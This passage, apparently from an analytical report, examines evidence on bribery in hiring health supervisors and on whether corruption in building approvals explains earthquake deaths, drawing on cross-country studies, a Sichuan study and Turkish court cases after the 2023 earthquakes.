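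He then looked for supervisor traits that predicted improvement. The surveys had collected 28 possible predictors, including schooling, reading, memory, personality, health knowledge and earlier performance as a health worker. Some came from games, including one in which each woman rolled a die 40 times in private and earned money for each roll she reported as a five or a six. In that game, 58% claimed more wins than 95% of honest players would get. He combined the useful traits into a supervisor performance index using LASSO, a statistical method that discards predictors that add little. Women with more education and higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning tended to rank higher on the index.

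By the end of the period, a supervisor who scored one standard deviation higher on the index raised the hospital births that each of her workers assisted by about 0.16 a month, from a starting average of 2.6. Newborn check-ups and nutrition advice improved too, but the gain in tuberculosis treatment was too small to distinguish from chance.

Weaver used the surveys to check hospital births in the six months before the supervisors started, and found no sign that promising supervisors had taken over groups that were already improving. He also asked officials who had taken no part in the hiring to rate the supervisors. Their ratings agreed with the government records, which makes it less likely that good scores came from doctored figures.

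The index is still a rough measure. It is based on 917 workers but only about 65 supervisors, which is a small number for choosing among 28 traits. It explains 16% of the variation in how much workers improved. Workers' own ratings of their supervisors predicted improvement beyond what the index captured, so workers had noticed something the tests missed. But adding these ratings and two other quality measures raised the explained share by only about two percentage points.

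### Whom an honest procedure would have hired

Weaver next worked out who would have won each post without bribes, using either a test of health knowledge or the official points system without the interview. Both methods require a guess about who would have applied, because some women may have stayed away from a contest they expected to be corrupt. His survey included these women too, since only existing health workers were eligible.

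His most detailed method uses each woman's survey answers about whether she would have applied against one equally strong rival, two rivals, and so on, if money and connections had played no part. One worker would have applied with a one-in-three chance of winning, but not with a one-in-four chance. Her score of 96% on the knowledge test gave her an estimated 71% chance of winning in her group, so he counts her as an applicant. Three others in the group would also have applied, but they scored 83%, 85% and 91%, so she would have won.

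Repeating this for every post gave two sets of hypothetical supervisors. The table shows each set's index score as a percentage of the score of the best available set of women. The ranges reflect uncertainty about who would have applied.

| Procedure | Published estimate | With the detailed model of who applies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hiring, with bribes | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Official points system | 86.1–90.5% | 86.2–90.0% |
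| Health-knowledge test | 82.3–84.2% | 83.5–84.2% |

The actual hires were clearly better than those the knowledge test would have produced, by 6.4 to 8.3 percentage points in the published figures. The Center for Global Development gives 4.3 to 8.7 points, based on the earlier version of the paper. The actual hires were about as good as those the official rules would have produced. They beat the lower estimate for the official rules by a statistically significant margin, but not the upper one. If the missing interview had identified talent well, the official rules would have scored between 88.9% and 90.6%.

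These percentages are not pass rates, so 90.6% does not mean that nine in ten supervisors were competent. The advantage over the knowledge test was about 0.4 standard deviations. For a group of 20 workers, that is roughly one more hospital birth a month by the end of the 20 months.

The result also depends on what bribery is compared with. Bribery did better than the exam and about as well as the official rules, but more than nine percentage points worse than the best available choice. The exam is a weak way to choose someone to manage 20 people because it tests little besides knowledge of the danger signs of pregnancy, which is only part of the job.

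The index is based entirely on supervisors who got their posts through a corrupt process, and the same traits might matter differently among honest women. But more than half of the hypothetical hires admitted having offered a bribe for the job, so they were not a separate, honest group. Weaver also found no sign that the index predicted performance differently for supervisors who had paid more or used connections.

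Workers' earnings from before the posts were announced, available for a quarter of the region, provide evidence that does not depend on the index. They reflect performance because the government paid the workers per service. The future supervisors had earned 28% more than the unsuccessful applicants and 46% more than the women who never applied, so the buyers were among the better health workers, judged on their earlier work.

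### When the highest bidder is also the abler candidate

When officials sell a post to the highest bidder, the winner's quality depends on whether abler applicants can also pay more. The table shows two invented pools of five women competing for one post. Ability is a score out of 100, and the other columns show the most each woman can pay, in months of salary.

| Applicant | Ability | Can pay, where the wealthier are abler | Can pay, where the wealthier are less able |
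|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 14 | 6 |
| B | 80 | 18 | 9 |
| C | 70 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 60 | 9 | 18 |
| E | 50 | 6 | 14 |

If every candidate offers all she can, the post costs 18 months' salary in both pools. In the pool where wealthier candidates are more able, B wins, and her ability is above the average of 70 that a lottery would give. In the pool where wealthier candidates are less able, D wins, and a lottery would have done better on average. Because the bribe is the same in both pools, its size doesn't show how much harm the sale does.

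The study's formal model adds a second influence, how much each candidate wants the job. Suppose there are 100 good candidates and 100 poor ones. The wealth of the poor candidates is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that of the good ones from w to 1 + w, so a positive w means that the good candidates are richer. A share p of the good candidates and 1 − p of the poor ones want the job badly, and the posts go to the richest of these keen candidates. If there are 100S posts and both kinds of candidate win some of them, the good candidates' share of the posts works out at

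p + p(1 − p)w / S.

If ability has no connection with keenness (p = 0.5) and w is 0.2, good candidates win 75% of 20 posts. If w is −0.2, they win only 25%. With 40 posts, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, because the outcome depends less on the richest bidders when there are more posts. Greater keenness among good candidates can offset their lower wealth. If 70% of good candidates and only 30% of weak ones want the job badly, good candidates still win 49% of the 20 posts when w is −0.2.

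In the health service, wealth and keenness for the job both mostly favoured good candidates. The richest applicants offered about six months' salary more than the poorest. Among equally wealthy applicants, those near the top of the index offered about five months' salary more than those near the bottom, apparently because they valued the job more. The evidence is weaker for keenness than for wealth, because the link between ability and bribes is not statistically significant among losing bidders alone.

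Banerjee and colleagues had listed government jobs among the slots that the deserving cannot pay more for, but here they usually could.

The correlation between wealth and quality varied across groups of workers, so Weaver could test the explanation. Services did well where the correlation was positive and poorly where it was negative. Weaver estimates that moving from a correlation of −0.5 to one of +0.5 would add about 0.46 hospital births a month per worker after 20 months, or 18% of the starting level, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9. Newborn visits followed the same pattern, nutrition advice followed it less clearly, and tuberculosis treatment did not change.

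The correlations were not randomly assigned, so something else about the groups might explain the difference. Weaver compared the groups on 18 characteristics, including wealth, education and village population, and found no statistically significant differences. But the groups with positive correlations started out slightly worse on every measure of service, and groups that start low may have more room to improve. They do not appear to have been improving faster before the supervisors arrived, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule this out.

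### A place in a ranking and a minimum standard

The health officials ranked applicants for a few posts, and each sale shut out everyone else in the group. A driving examiner, by contrast, can approve any number of people, so none of them has to outbid the others for a licence.

Suppose the five invented applicants want a licence that requires an ability of 75, which only A and B have. Officials sell it to anyone for eight months' salary. In the pool where wealthier applicants are abler, A, B, C and D buy one, though C and D lack the required ability. In the pool where wealthier applicants are less able, B, C, D and E buy one, though only B has the required ability. A, the ablest of the five, cannot afford it. If the price drops to five months' salary, everyone in both pools buys a licence, so the correlation between wealth and ability makes no difference.

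When bidders compete for a single post, the price rises until only one is left, so the sale at least selects for willingness to pay. An official who can issue unlimited licences has little reason to hold out for the highest bidder, and a low price screens out almost no one. In Delhi, where willingness to pay did not rise with driving skill, a broker's fee came to about 15 hours' wages. That was too low to keep many bad drivers out, even if wealth had been strongly linked to driving ability.

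All the applicants for the supervisory posts already worked as community health workers. They had therefore also passed an earlier selection, and even the least able winner knew the job she would supervise. The study therefore does not support selling a nursing post to someone without training, or selling any other approval that is the public's only protection against incompetence.

The results also do not carry over to every kind of favouritism in hiring. *Patronage and selection in public sector organizations* uses records of all public employees in Brazil from 1997 to 2014 and the results of close elections to show that political connections strongly affected who got public jobs. The people hired for political reasons were less competent. Brazil's politicians were rewarding support, which may have had little to do with ability, whereas the health officials mainly gave jobs in return for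 money, which in most of their groups happened to correlate with ability.

### Costs outside the comparison

Even a well-chosen supervisor may not do the work. Olken and Pande cite a survey of six developing countries in which 35% of public health workers were absent when researchers made unannounced visits. Weaver guards against this problem better than most researchers who study hiring, because he built his index from services delivered rather than qualifications. But the service records would not show whether a supervisor took money from patients or from the workers under her.

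A supervisor who paid a bribe for her job might well want to recover the money. Transparency International's *Inappropriate selection for jobs, promotions and training* (2016) notes that some health systems demand payment for a job and again for each promotion, and warns that workers may pass the cost on to patients. A high salary can make this unnecessary. *Measuring Rents from Public Employment* (Barton, Bold and Sandefur, 2017) found that Kenyan teachers hired into the civil service earned more than twice what they would otherwise have earned, and that differences in skill did not explain the gap. If half of a supervisor's salary were a premium of this kind, she could recover a bribe of 17 months' salary in 34 months without taking anything from patients.

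Selling promotions may also discourage the workers who hope for one. *Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2022) reports a field experiment with Sierra Leone's health ministry in which linking community health workers' promotions to their performance made them more productive. The experiment did not study bribes, but it suggests a benefit of merit-based promotion that a comparison of hires misses. If the officials in Weaver's study had followed the points system, the supervisors they appointed might have been no better, but hundreds of other workers might have had a reason to work harder.

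Bribery could also change who becomes a health worker. In a recruitment experiment in Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2015, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*) varied how strongly advertisements for a new health post stressed career prospects. Stressing them attracted workers who made 29% more household visits. A service known to sell promotions offers much weaker career prospects to able women without savings, so some of them may never join. Weaver could account for workers who did not apply to be supervisors, but not for women who never joined the service.

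### What the study implies for anti-corruption policy

Weaver concludes that who gets the posts matters far more than the size of the bribes. He estimates that a supervisor who scores 0.1 standard deviations higher on the index is worth about 60 months of a supervisor's salary to society each year, counting only newborn deaths avoided through hospital births and valuing a life at $100,000. At that rate, replacing bribery with the knowledge test would have cost society about 240 months' salary per post each year. The bribe is a one-time payment of 17 months' salary, and it transfers money from one person to another. The calculation depends on a long chain of estimates, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if some of them were substantially wrong.

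According to the Center for Global Development, the earlier version of the study used the same reasoning to identify where corrupt hiring does damage, and it urged governments to pay more attention to how they appoint middle managers. A reformer would first need to find out whether the people who can pay are also the ones who can do the job. If they are not, almost any honest procedure, even a lottery, should improve the service. But if those who can pay are also capable, ending the bribes will not improve the choice of supervisors unless the new procedure tests for the abilities the job requires.

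## Earthquake deaths and corruption across countries

The officials in Weaver's study sold posts to women who were mostly able to do the work. A builder who buys a permit may likewise put up a sound building, but neighbours can't tell by looking whether a building is sound. An earthquake tests every building in its area, and newspapers often blame corruption for the ones that fall. Seismologists and economists have tried to check this claim by comparing earthquake damage with measures of corruption, mostly across countries and once within a Chinese province.

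### From a payment to a collapse

An investigator can blame a collapse on a purchased approval only if four links hold:

1. Somebody paid the approver.
2. The approver gave the approval because of the payment.
3. The building had a defect that an honest check would have caught.
4. That defect caused the collapse.

A builder may have paid only to speed up a permit he would have received anyway. A contractor may have cheated the owner by leaving out steel after an honest inspector left, without bribing anyone. The shaking may have been strong enough to bring down even a building without defects. Even if each of the four links between a bribe and a collapse holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, all four hold in only 41% of collapses.

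Finished concrete hides much of the evidence. *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) describes construction as a process of concealment, from the foundations to the final coat of paint. A concrete column gets much of its resistance to earthquakes from the steel bars inside it, which an inspector can count only before the builders pour the concrete. Geoscientist (2011) reports that tower blocks collapsed in Taiwan in 1999 because the builders had packed out the concrete walls with industrial margarine drums. A collapse may expose missing steel, but to prove a payment, an investigator needs a witness, a confession or a money trail, perhaps decades after the event.

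### What the 83% counts

The seismologists Ambraseys and Bilham compared whole countries, which avoided the problem of individual buildings. They compiled a catalogue of earthquake deaths from sources such as government reports and aid agency records. It separates people killed when shaking brought down their homes from those killed by tsunamis, landslides and fires. Collapsing homes killed an average of 18,300 people a year after 1980, or about 550,000 over 30 years.

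For corruption they used Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which then ran from 0 (highly corrupt) to 10 (no perceived corruption). It combined 13 polls from ten institutions on how common and how large bribes were in each country. Poor countries tend to score badly, and poverty also weakens buildings directly, through cheap materials and untrained builders. To separate the two influences, Ambraseys and Bilham fitted a line that predicts a country's score from its average income. They then calculated what they call an expectation index:

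expectation index = actual score − score predicted from income.

If the line predicts a score of 4.5 and a country scores 3, that country's index is −1.5. Ambraseys and Bilham call a country with a negative index "anomalously corrupt". These countries had 82.6% of the deaths from building collapse between 1980 and 2010, which is the source of the widely quoted 83%.

The 83% figure therefore means that roughly 454,000 of the 550,000 victims died in countries with worse perceived corruption than their income predicts. It is not the share killed by corruption, because it includes anyone in a country such as Haiti who died in an honestly approved building or in a mud house that no official ever inspected. "Anomalously corrupt" is relative to income, so a very poor country that scores 2 where the line predicts 1.8 counts as less corrupt than expected, even if it is among the most corrupt overall.

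Whether 83% is high depends on how many of the people exposed to earthquakes live in these countries. If that share is e, the risk of death there, relative to the risk elsewhere, is

(0.826 / 0.174) ÷ (e / (1−e)).

| Share of exposed people who live in anomalously corrupt countries | Their risk relative to exposed people elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 times |
| 70% | 2.0 times |
| 83% | About the same |
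| 90% | Half |

The article doesn't give this share, but it does compare particular countries. In 2010, for example, a magnitude 7 earthquake killed nobody in New Zealand, while another killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. But Haiti is also far poorer than New Zealand, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of corruption from that of poverty, as the expectation index was meant to do.

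The 83% also depends heavily on a few disasters, although it is based on half a million deaths. Ambraseys and Bilham report that estimates for Haiti alone range from fewer than 85,000 deaths, which they consider probably accurate, to 300,000. If their total includes 85,000 for Haiti, leaving that earthquake out lowers the 83% to about 79%, and using the highest estimate raises it to about 87%. One more disaster of 85,000 deaths, in a country just above the line, would have lowered it to 72%. Chance strongly affects such tolls. According to the article, an earthquake on a winter night is likely to kill two to five times as many people as one on a summer morning.

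Ambraseys and Bilham concede that their correlation can't separate the effects of poverty and corruption, and that their figures have no predictive value. They still think corruption probably explains many of the deaths in countries below the line, because the wealthiest countries hit by earthquakes can afford good materials and training. This argument is reasonable for a rich country with many collapsed buildings, but much weaker for Haiti, which couldn't afford either.

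### Recent opinions about old buildings

A building's strength depends on how honest the inspectors were when it went up, perhaps 40 years before the earthquake. Transparency International has published its corruption index only since 1995. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge the problem and assume that scores for 1980–95 would have resembled the later ones, because the index changed only slowly after 1995. That may be true, but officials of a very different government may have approved a block of flats built in 1960.

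Old buildings could also explain part of the pattern without any corruption. Japan had many deaths despite its high income and low perceived corruption, which Ambraseys and Bilham attribute to buildings in Kobe that predated the country's earthquake code. Many buildings in the countries below the line could also have predated their countries' codes. Treating Japan as an exception for this reason requires checking the age of collapsed buildings elsewhere too.

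Purchased approvals can explain earthquake deaths only where buildings needed approval. After the Nepal earthquake of 2015, Global Anticorruption Blog's *Death by Corruption* called the 83% figure the best evidence that corruption causes earthquake deaths, and cited reports that officials in Kathmandu took money to overlook bad construction. A reader who said he was close to the disaster replied that most of the damage was to old mud houses, and that rural people built their own homes where no building code applied. If he was right, purchased approvals can't explain most of those deaths, even though Kathmandu may have had many corrupt inspectors.

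The comparison with income could also bias the result in either direction. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Adjusting Corruption Perception Index Scores for National Wealth* (2018) made a similar comparison for 167 countries and mentions the view that corruption affects national wealth more than wealth affects perceived corruption. If corruption makes a country poor, its low income predicts a bad score, so the country may not look anomalous. An oil discovery can have the opposite effect. It raises a country's income, which can make the country's score worse than its income predicts even if its officials are no more corrupt than before.

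### Comparing earthquakes of similar strength

A regression can allow for some of these differences. Escaleras, Anbarci and Register (2006), in *Public Sector Corruption and Natural Disasters*, studied 344 major earthquakes in 42 countries between 1975 and 2003. They used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that are usually small and occasionally enormous. In its usual form, it looks like this:

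expected deaths = exp(a + b × corruption + c × magnitude + other controls).

If b is positive, each extra point of corruption multiplies expected deaths by the same factor. If b were 0.2, the factor would be about 1.22.

Escaleras and colleagues controlled for each earthquake's magnitude and distance from population centres, and for the country's earthquake frequency and level of development. Frequency matters because governments that often face earthquakes have more reason to enforce building codes. With these controls, they found that more corrupt countries had significantly more deaths. This is better evidence than the 83% figure because it compares earthquakes of similar strength and includes those that killed few people.

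They also allowed for the possibility that other variables in the model partly cause corruption. Disasters bring in relief money that officials can steal, so deaths and corruption could rise together even if every building inspector were honest. Two of the three economists, Escaleras and Register, later found signs of such an effect. Their *Public Sector Corruption and Natural Hazards* (2016) found a strong relationship between natural hazards and corruption in 75 countries, according to the summary in *Corruption, homelessness and disasters* (Breen, Gillanders and McMullan, 2023).

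Causes that accompany corruption are harder to rule out. A year before their corruption paper, the same three economists published another explanation of earthquake deaths in *Earthquake fatalities* (Anbarci, Escaleras and Register, 2005). They argued that low income and inequality prevent societies from acting together to write and enforce building codes, strengthen old buildings and keep people off dangerous land. A country with these problems is likely to have corrupt officials too. If a regression leaves out any of these problems or measures them badly, their effect on deaths can appear to be an effect of corruption.

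None of these studies has data on bribes to building inspectors. A country's corruption score covers customs officers, judges and police as well as permit offices, so a link between the score and earthquake deaths could come from stolen relief funds or bad hospitals. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of national corruption on deaths would not show that anyone had bought approval for a building that collapsed.

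### Newer studies of disasters in many countries

In *Corruption Kills*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cevik and Jalles (2023) found that deaths from natural disasters of all kinds, including floods and epidemics, rose with corruption. They used data on 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as geography. They also capped the most extreme death rates so that a single catastrophe couldn't dominate the result.

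The size of the effect is unclear. Cevik and Jalles write that moving from the least to the most corrupt country implies a sixfold increase in deaths per head. But their estimated coefficient on corruption is about 0.02, and they describe the corruption index as running from 0 to 6. If the index entered the model on that scale, a six-point difference would raise deaths per head by only about 13%, since exp(6 × 0.0207) = 1.13.

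The timing doesn't fit an explanation based on building permits either. The model relates deaths to corruption in the previous year, but most buildings were built long before then. If the effect is real, it is more likely to come from rescue services, relief or hospitals than from building inspections.

Breen and colleagues measured bribery for permits more directly, using World Bank surveys that asked firms whether officials had expected or requested an "informal gift or payment" for a construction permit. On average, 32% of firms that had applied for one said yes. Breen and colleagues compared these answers with the number of people left homeless by 73 disasters in 42 countries between 2006 and 2016. A rise of one percentage point in the share of firms reporting such demands was associated with about 15% more people left homeless. When the model also included bribery in general, only construction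 bribery had a significant association with more homelessness, as one would expect if bad buildings were responsible.

The estimate looks too large to be reliable. A difference of one standard deviation in the survey answers (19 percentage points) would imply about 14 times as many homeless people. The model gives each country its own baseline, so a country with only one disaster contributes nothing to the estimate. With 73 disasters in 42 countries, few comparisons remain. Only about six of the disasters (8%) were earthquakes.

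Breen and colleagues make no causal claim. They point out that most of the surveyed firms were in manufacturing or services, so their permits were probably not for housing, but they argue that officials who take bribes for commercial buildings are likely to do the same for homes. Their measure avoids one weakness of perception indices, where experts may rate a country as corrupt because they have seen its buildings collapse. It provides some evidence for the first of the four links, although it records officials' requests for money rather than payments. It can't show whether those who paid were buying a faster decision or approval for a building that should have been refused.

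### One earthquake in one province

The earthquake that struck Sichuan in May 2008 killed 87,587 people, most of them in collapsing buildings. *Institutional Weakness and Societal Vulnerability* (Cao 2022) linked official damage surveys of 1,065 public buildings there to the officials in charge when they were built, between 1978 and 2007. The study therefore avoids comparing different countries or using recent opinions to judge old buildings.

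Cao looked at patronage instead of bribes, on which he had no data. A county counted as connected in a given year if its governor or party secretary shared a hometown with a leader of the prefecture above it. Such ties could help superiors supervise their subordinates or protect negligent subordinates from punishment.

Suppose that county A had a connected governor in the 1990s but not in the 1980s, and that 30% of its buildings from the 1990s collapsed, against 18% of those from the 1980s. County B had no connection in either decade, and 15% of its buildings from the 1990s collapsed, against 17% of those from the 1980s. The collapse rate for newer buildings was 12 percentage points higher than for older ones in A and 2 points lower in B, so the estimated effect of the connection is an increase of 14 points.

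In the real data, buildings from years when a county had its connection were 13 percentage points more likely to collapse partly or fully. Their risk was about 29% rather than 16%, an increase of 83% (unrelated to the other 83% figure). Buildings from before the connection showed no extra damage, and the difference shrank after the connection ended. A permanent weakness of the connected counties, such as poor soil, would not produce this pattern.

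Several details suggest that the officials enforced the building code badly. The connections mattered most where the shaking was about as strong as the code required buildings to withstand. Buildings that met the code should have survived there, whereas stronger shaking can destroy even sound buildings and weaker shaking may spare bad ones. The effect came mainly from governors, who were in charge of enforcement, rather than from party secretaries. Private donors or investors in a project reduced or even cancelled the effect, perhaps because they checked the work themselves.

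Schools and hospitals suffered from the connections, but government headquarters did not. Cao suggests that officials enforced the code when their own safety was at stake. But the reason may be simpler. According to an account of the damage published by the China Media Project, government buildings mostly had reinforced concrete frames and suffered little damage. If few of them were likely to collapse whichever official was in charge, a bad official would have made little visible difference.

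Within the same county, buildings did worse if they were built in years when a connected official was in office, even after Cao allows for the type of building and other features. The force of nature, which Sichuan's acting vice-governor blamed for the school collapses, can't explain that difference. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence for the last two links, that some buildings had defects that proper enforcement would probably have prevented, and that those defects contributed to their collapse.

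The evidence for the first two links is much weaker. Cao says "shirking or corruption" may explain the poor enforcement, but a damage survey can't show whether a governor's inspectors took bribes or were never sent. Politicians may also ignore safety rules to win votes, which can leave the same weak buildings as bribery. *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, a preprint on Turkey's 2023 earthquake, argues that damage differs between places partly because their politicians have different incentives to uphold safety rules.

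## Approved buildings that fell: Turkey, Mexico City and Bangkok

Courts and official inquiries can examine a single collapse in far more detail than a comparison of countries can. After the earthquakes in Mexico City in 2017, southern Turkey in 2023 and Bangkok in 2025, investigators examined who had designed, built and approved some of the buildings that fell. They often identified what was wrong with a building, but no court in these three places is known to have found that anyone bribed an approver. Korean courts did find bribery behind the 1995 collapse of a Seoul department store, which happened without an earthquake.

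The table shows what was known by late November 2026 about each of the four links between a payment and a collapse.

| Case | Somebody paid the approver | The payment led to the approval | An honest check would have caught a defect | The defect caused the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isias Hotel, Adıyaman, Turkey | Unknown | Unknown | Found by a trial court, appeal open | Found by a trial court, appeal open |
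| Buildings under Turkey's 2018 amnesty | Yes, a legal fee to the state | Yes, by law | Unknown for most buildings | Unknown for most buildings |
| Colegio Rébsamen, Mexico City | Bribe unknown | Unknown | Proved in court | Proved in court |
| State Audit Office tower, Bangkok | Alleged | Unknown | Found by an official inquiry | Found by an official inquiry |
| Sampoong department store, Seoul | Proved in court | Proved in court | Proved in court | Proved in court |

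### Turkey's inspectors and the builders who paid them

An earthquake near Izmit killed about 17,000 people in 1999, most of them in collapsing homes. Two years later Turkey gave the inspection of new buildings to private companies of architects and engineers. The system started in pilot provinces, including Hatay, Gaziantep and Adana, and was extended to the whole country in 2011. Until 2019 contractors could choose and pay the company that inspected their buildings, according to The New Arab's *Never on the stand* (2024), a year-long investigation into the collapses of 2023. Owners and contractors had long treated inspection as a formality.

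Since 2019 the ministry responsible for construction has certified the companies and assigned one to each project. This addresses the conflict of interest that undermined Gujarat's pollution audits, but almost every building standing in 2023 predated the change.

Municipalities kept the power to draw up zoning plans, issue permits to build and to occupy, fine contractors and tear down illegal additions. An inspection company's honest approval means little if the municipality ignores what the contractor does afterwards. Emir Şahin, a technician at one such company, told The New Arab about a site he inspected in Nizip, a district of Gaziantep. The building next door had a ground-floor balcony that was not in its approved plan. When he asked how this was possible, the contractor said he would add the same balcony to the new building once the inspection was over. Şahin also said that threats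 against inspectors, including death threats, were common, so an inspector may give in without receiving any money.

### Which buildings fell in Hatay

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes, of about magnitude 7.8 and 7.6, struck southern Turkey and killed more than 50,000 people in the country. In Hatay, one of the worst-hit provinces, the authorities counted 5,885 wrecked buildings, the vast majority built before 1999. Of the 29,997 buildings that companies had inspected under the new rules, only 98 collapsed, or about one in 300.

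The New Arab does not report how many uninspected buildings Hatay had, but an exact number isn't necessary for the comparison. The other 5,787 wrecked buildings were uninspected, so the two collapse rates would be equal only if Hatay had about 1.8 million uninspected buildings, more than one per inhabitant. If it had 300,000, 1.9% of them would have fallen, about six times the rate for inspected buildings.

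That is a surprisingly good record for inspectors paid by the builders. It can't be credited to the inspections alone, because the inspected buildings were also newer and followed a later earthquake code. Builders may also have been using better concrete and steel by then, whether or not anyone checked. The strength of the shaking also affected which buildings fell, so 98 is not a count of false passes.

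The location of the 98 buildings is more suspicious. Civil engineers told The New Arab that about 50 of them stood in Odabaşı, one neighbourhood of Antakya, the provincial capital. Odabaşı lies near a river on loose ground that can swell or behave like a liquid in an earthquake. A local lawyer said the municipality had allowed three or four floors there 10 to 12 years earlier, then eight to ten a few years later, without new soil studies. If he is right, the zoning decision may have done more harm than any inspector, because an inspection company could check a ten-storey block against its plans and still approve a building that should not have been built on that ground.

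Ilgım Apartmanı, one of the blocks in Odabaşı, was ten storeys high and three years old. The official expert report attributed the collapse to the strength of the earthquake and found nobody responsible. A lawyer who lost four relatives there said investigators had collected too little material for a proper analysis, and workers had cleared the rubble before anyone could collect more. The report is therefore weak evidence that the building was sound, but this doesn't mean the building was defective.

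### The amnesty of 2018

Turkey's construction amnesties legalise irregular buildings for a fee. The 2018 amnesty, which the state called *imar barışı* (roughly "construction peace"), let owners register a building on their own declaration, without an engineer's inspection. The law left owners responsible for earthquake resistance. The state collected about 17 billion lira ($3.77 billion) from the scheme in 2018 and 2019.

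By the measure used for driving licences, the amnesty had a screening power of 1. The fee depended on the property's value, not its strength, and the owner of a dangerous block could register it as easily as the owner of a sound one. A tenant could tell from the certificate only that someone had filled in a form and paid. Owners didn't need to bribe an official, because the government had waived the check and published the fee.

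In most collapse cases, investigators can find the defect but not the payment. Under the amnesty, the payments are on record and the law specifies what they bought, but hardly anyone knows which of the registered buildings had dangerous defects or fell because of them.

The engineers' chamber in Hatay has tried to find out, but lacks the data. Ministry of Justice officials recommended collecting samples from every collapsed building. But according to field reports by a lawyers' association, investigators in the districts of Nurdağı and İslahiye sampled only buildings that had a contractor. This left out homes that families had built themselves, which were probably the most likely to have used an amnesty. Any comparison based on those samples would understate how much the amnesties contributed to the disaster.

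Even a complete count would not show how many people the 2018 amnesty killed, because the certificates did not weaken the buildings, and many of them would probably have remained in use without one. Governments had been issuing amnesties since 1948. After the 1999 earthquake a parliamentary commission recommended ending them, but eight more followed. The larger harm may have come from repeating amnesties, since a builder who expects another one has less reason to obtain a permit or follow the code. In the 2018 amnesty, the government also gave up a chance to identify weak buildings when their owners came forward. Istanbul's mayor said after the earthquakes that about 317,000 buildings in his city had used a construction amnesty.

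### The Isias Hotel trial

The Grand Isias Hotel in Adıyaman killed 72 people when it collapsed, including school volleyball players from northern Cyprus and a group of tour guides. The municipality had granted it permits in 1993 and 2001. In December 2024 a court sentenced the hotel's owner and its architect to more than 18 years in prison each. Prosecutors then tried six municipal employees. NTV's *72 kişinin öldüğü İsias Otel davasında karar çıktı!* (2026) describes their posts and the permits.

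In January 2026 the court sentenced a former deputy mayor, the zoning director who had signed the 2001 permit, and the head of the permit office to ten years each. It acquitted the zoning director who had approved the 1993 permit, a permit-office technician, and a labourer who had worked in the building-control unit. The convicted men stayed free pending appeal but were banned from leaving the country.

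Bianet's *Three former municipal officials sentenced to 10 years over deadly hotel collapse* reports that a lawyer told the court the hotel stood 27 metres high, above its legal limit, and that official records confirmed this but the authorities had done nothing. Anyone could have checked the height by measuring the building. In Delhi, verifiable rules like this seemed to restrain officials who might otherwise have sold an exemption. In Adıyaman, the breach was on record but apparently had no consequences until the building fell, so a verifiable rule protects people only if a superior checks and is willing to act.

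The three officials were convicted of "conscious negligence", which in Turkish law means they foresaw a possible harm but trusted it would not happen. The victims' families wanted a conviction for "probable intent", which means accepting the harm and going ahead anyway, and can bring a life sentence. Yenidüzen's *Gerçekleşmeyeceğini umarak ve şanslarına güvenerek hareket ettiler* summarises the court's 160-page explanation. The judges noted that official maps had once placed Adıyaman in a low-risk zone, that the city had not recently suffered earthquakes of this size and that many years had passed since the permits. They also noted that most of the defendants lived in Adıyaman.

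The old hazard map is a good reason not to judge a 1993 permit by 2023 standards. Where the defendants lived matters less, because an official can live in a city without staying in the hotel whose permit he signed.

None of the reported charges alleges a bribe. The verdict is equally consistent with an official taking money, doing a favour, avoiding a quarrel with a prominent businessman or never reading the file. The acquitted labourer's lawyer said his client was a clerk without the training or authority to inspect construction. If the municipality staffed building control with such people, false passes would have been likely even without bribes.

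In July 2026 an expert report for the families' compensation case assigned 28% of the fault to public bodies: 20% to the municipality, 6% to the environment ministry and 2% to the national disaster agency, according to Yenidüzen's *İsias Otel tazminat davasında bilirkişi raporu* (2026). These percentages are a legal judgement about fault, not an estimate of how much honest officials would have reduced the risk of collapse.

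### How other officials have fared in court

Turkish prosecutors need permission from a governor, a minister or the president before they can investigate officials for acts in the course of their duties. The New Arab reviewed about a dozen case files in Hatay and Gaziantep and found that prosecutors regularly separated the officials' files from those of contractors and engineers. In 2024 almost all the officials' files were still waiting for permission.

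The case of Gözde Apartmanı in İslahiye, where 25 people died, shows why the delay matters. In August 2000 an engineer warned in a soil report that the ground might liquefy, and recommended deep foundations. The municipality had already let construction start in 1998 without the report. The engineer went on trial. The district governor could identify only two of the municipal officials who had signed the permit, and one of them was dead. In 2023 the governor allowed an investigation of the municipality's technical affairs manager, but more than a year later lawyers had seen no progress. In nearby Nurdağı, a bulldozer demolished the damaged municipal building about eight days after the earthquakes, and a newspaper later reported that the loss of documents was obstructing trials.

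More officials had reached court by 2026, but few judgments were final. One case concerns Furkan Apartmanı, the only building in Nizip to collapse, where 51 people died. In February 2026 a court gave five years each to a former deputy zoning manager and two civil engineers who had signed the occupancy permit. It dropped a charge of misuse of office against the former zoning manager because the time limit had passed. The private engineer responsible for supervising the construction got 16 years and eight months. Oflaz reports in *İstinaf mahkemesi, 51 kişinin öldüğü Furkan Apartmanı davasını ikinci kez bozdu* that the appeal court then quashed the judgment for the second time, partly because the trial court had not explained why it convicted the officials only of ordinary negligence.

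Appeal judges have sent both convictions and acquittals back to trial courts. In Malatya, a court had sentenced two former mayors to eight years and ten months over the collapse of a block in which eight people died. The appeal court quashed those sentences and five others for inadequate reasoning and investigation, according to BirGün's *İstinaf, depremde yıkılan Güner Sitesi davasında yerel mahkemenin kararını bozdu*. In November 2026 the same appeal court quashed the acquittal of officials over Hamidiye Sitesi in Kahramanmaraş, where 148 people died, because nobody had resolved the contradictions between expert reports. The contractor, sentenced to 21 years at trial, remained in custody, according to Haberler's *148 kişinin öldüğü Hamidiye Sitesi davasında beraat bozuldu! Yeni bilirkişi raporu istendi* (2026).

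Some courts are still trying to establish who signed what. Judges in Adana overturned the sentences in the case of Cemil Çapar Apartmanı in Antakya, where 52 people died, and ordered a new forensic examination of signatures and a review of the defendants' phone records (Son Dakika, *İstinaf, Cemil Çapar Apartmanı davasında verilen cezaları bozdu*, 2026).

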